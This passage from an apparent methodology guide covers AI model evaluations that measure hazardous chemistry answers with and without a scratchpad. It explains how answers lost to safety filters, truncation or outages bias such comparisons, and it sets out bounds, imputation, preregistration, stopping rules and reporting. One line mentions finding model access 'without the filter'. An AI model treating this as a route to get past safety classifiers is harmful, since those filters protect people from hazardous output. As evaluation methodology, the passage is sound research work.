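If the same share of lost answers were hazardous in both conditions, the scratchpad rate would be higher whatever that share was. If 20% of the lost scratchpad answers were hazardous, more than 71% of the lost plain answers would have to be hazardous for the direction to reverse.

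That could happen if the filter blocked plain prompts for their chemistry and scratchpad prompts mainly for their format, as Anthropic's reasoning filter might. The stop details would help settle this. Suppose they showed 60 chemistry blocks in each condition and another 90 format blocks in the scratchpad condition. If nearly all the chemistry blocks were hazardous, they would add about 60 hazardous answers to each condition and leave the difference unchanged. The direction would then reverse only if at least 28 of the other 40 lost plain answers were hazardous and none of the other 160 lost scratchpad answers were. The team could reasonably conclude that the scratchpad raised the rate among these prompts, but not by how much.

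Claims about other prompts must also account for chance. An ordinary significance test on each cell of the table would treat the assumed answers as real data and give p-values that are too small. Multiple imputation solves this by filling in the lost answers at random many times, at the assumed rate, and adding the variation between the filled-in versions to the standard error.

### Decisions to make before the run

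Before the first call, the study's plan should specify the main estimand, the order of the outcome tests, the token limit, the time limit and the retry rule. It should also name any correction the team intends to use and the features that correction will rely on, since the log has to include those features. NAAIMES considers preregistration best practice and describes a demanding version, in which evaluators review and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start work with the model. Writing a draft report with an empty outcome table would force the team to make most of these choices.

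The plan should also set a maximum acceptable loss rate. When two conditions are compared, the width of the worst-case range is the sum of their loss rates. In the scratchpad study, loss rates of 10% and 22% give a range 32 percentage points wide. A team that wants to be sure of detecting the direction of a five-point difference among its prompts, whatever the lost answers were, has to keep the combined loss below 5%. If that isn't realistic, the team needs a defensible correction or a different estimand.

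An early check can save most of the cost of a run that has gone wrong. Suppose the scratchpad team expects filters to block no more than 5% of prompts, and decides to pause the run if they block 10 or more of the first 100 in either condition. If a condition's true rate is 5%, this rule would pause the run by mistake about 3% of the time. At the scratchpad condition's 15% rate, it would pause the run about 94% of the time. The first 100 prompts should be chosen at random, and the team should alternate between conditions so that an outage affects both.

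The next step depends on the cause. After a server outage, the team can wait and repeat the lost calls. If too many answers are truncated, the team needs to raise the token limit and rerun both conditions. If a filter is blocking one condition more than the other, extra calls won't help, and the team has to change the prompts, find access without the filter or measure the service instead of the model. Inspect's error threshold won't catch this kind of blocking unless "fail_on_refusal" is on.

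Whoever decides whether to stop a run should see the outcome counts but not the scores. Otherwise the team might abandon a run because it disliked the result and blame the missing answers. The CONSORT (2025) checklist requires trial researchers to report the dates of recruitment and follow-up and, if relevant, why the trial ended or was stopped. Researchers running a model study should likewise report the dates of every run they abandon and why they stopped it, along with the number of attempts and their outcome categories.
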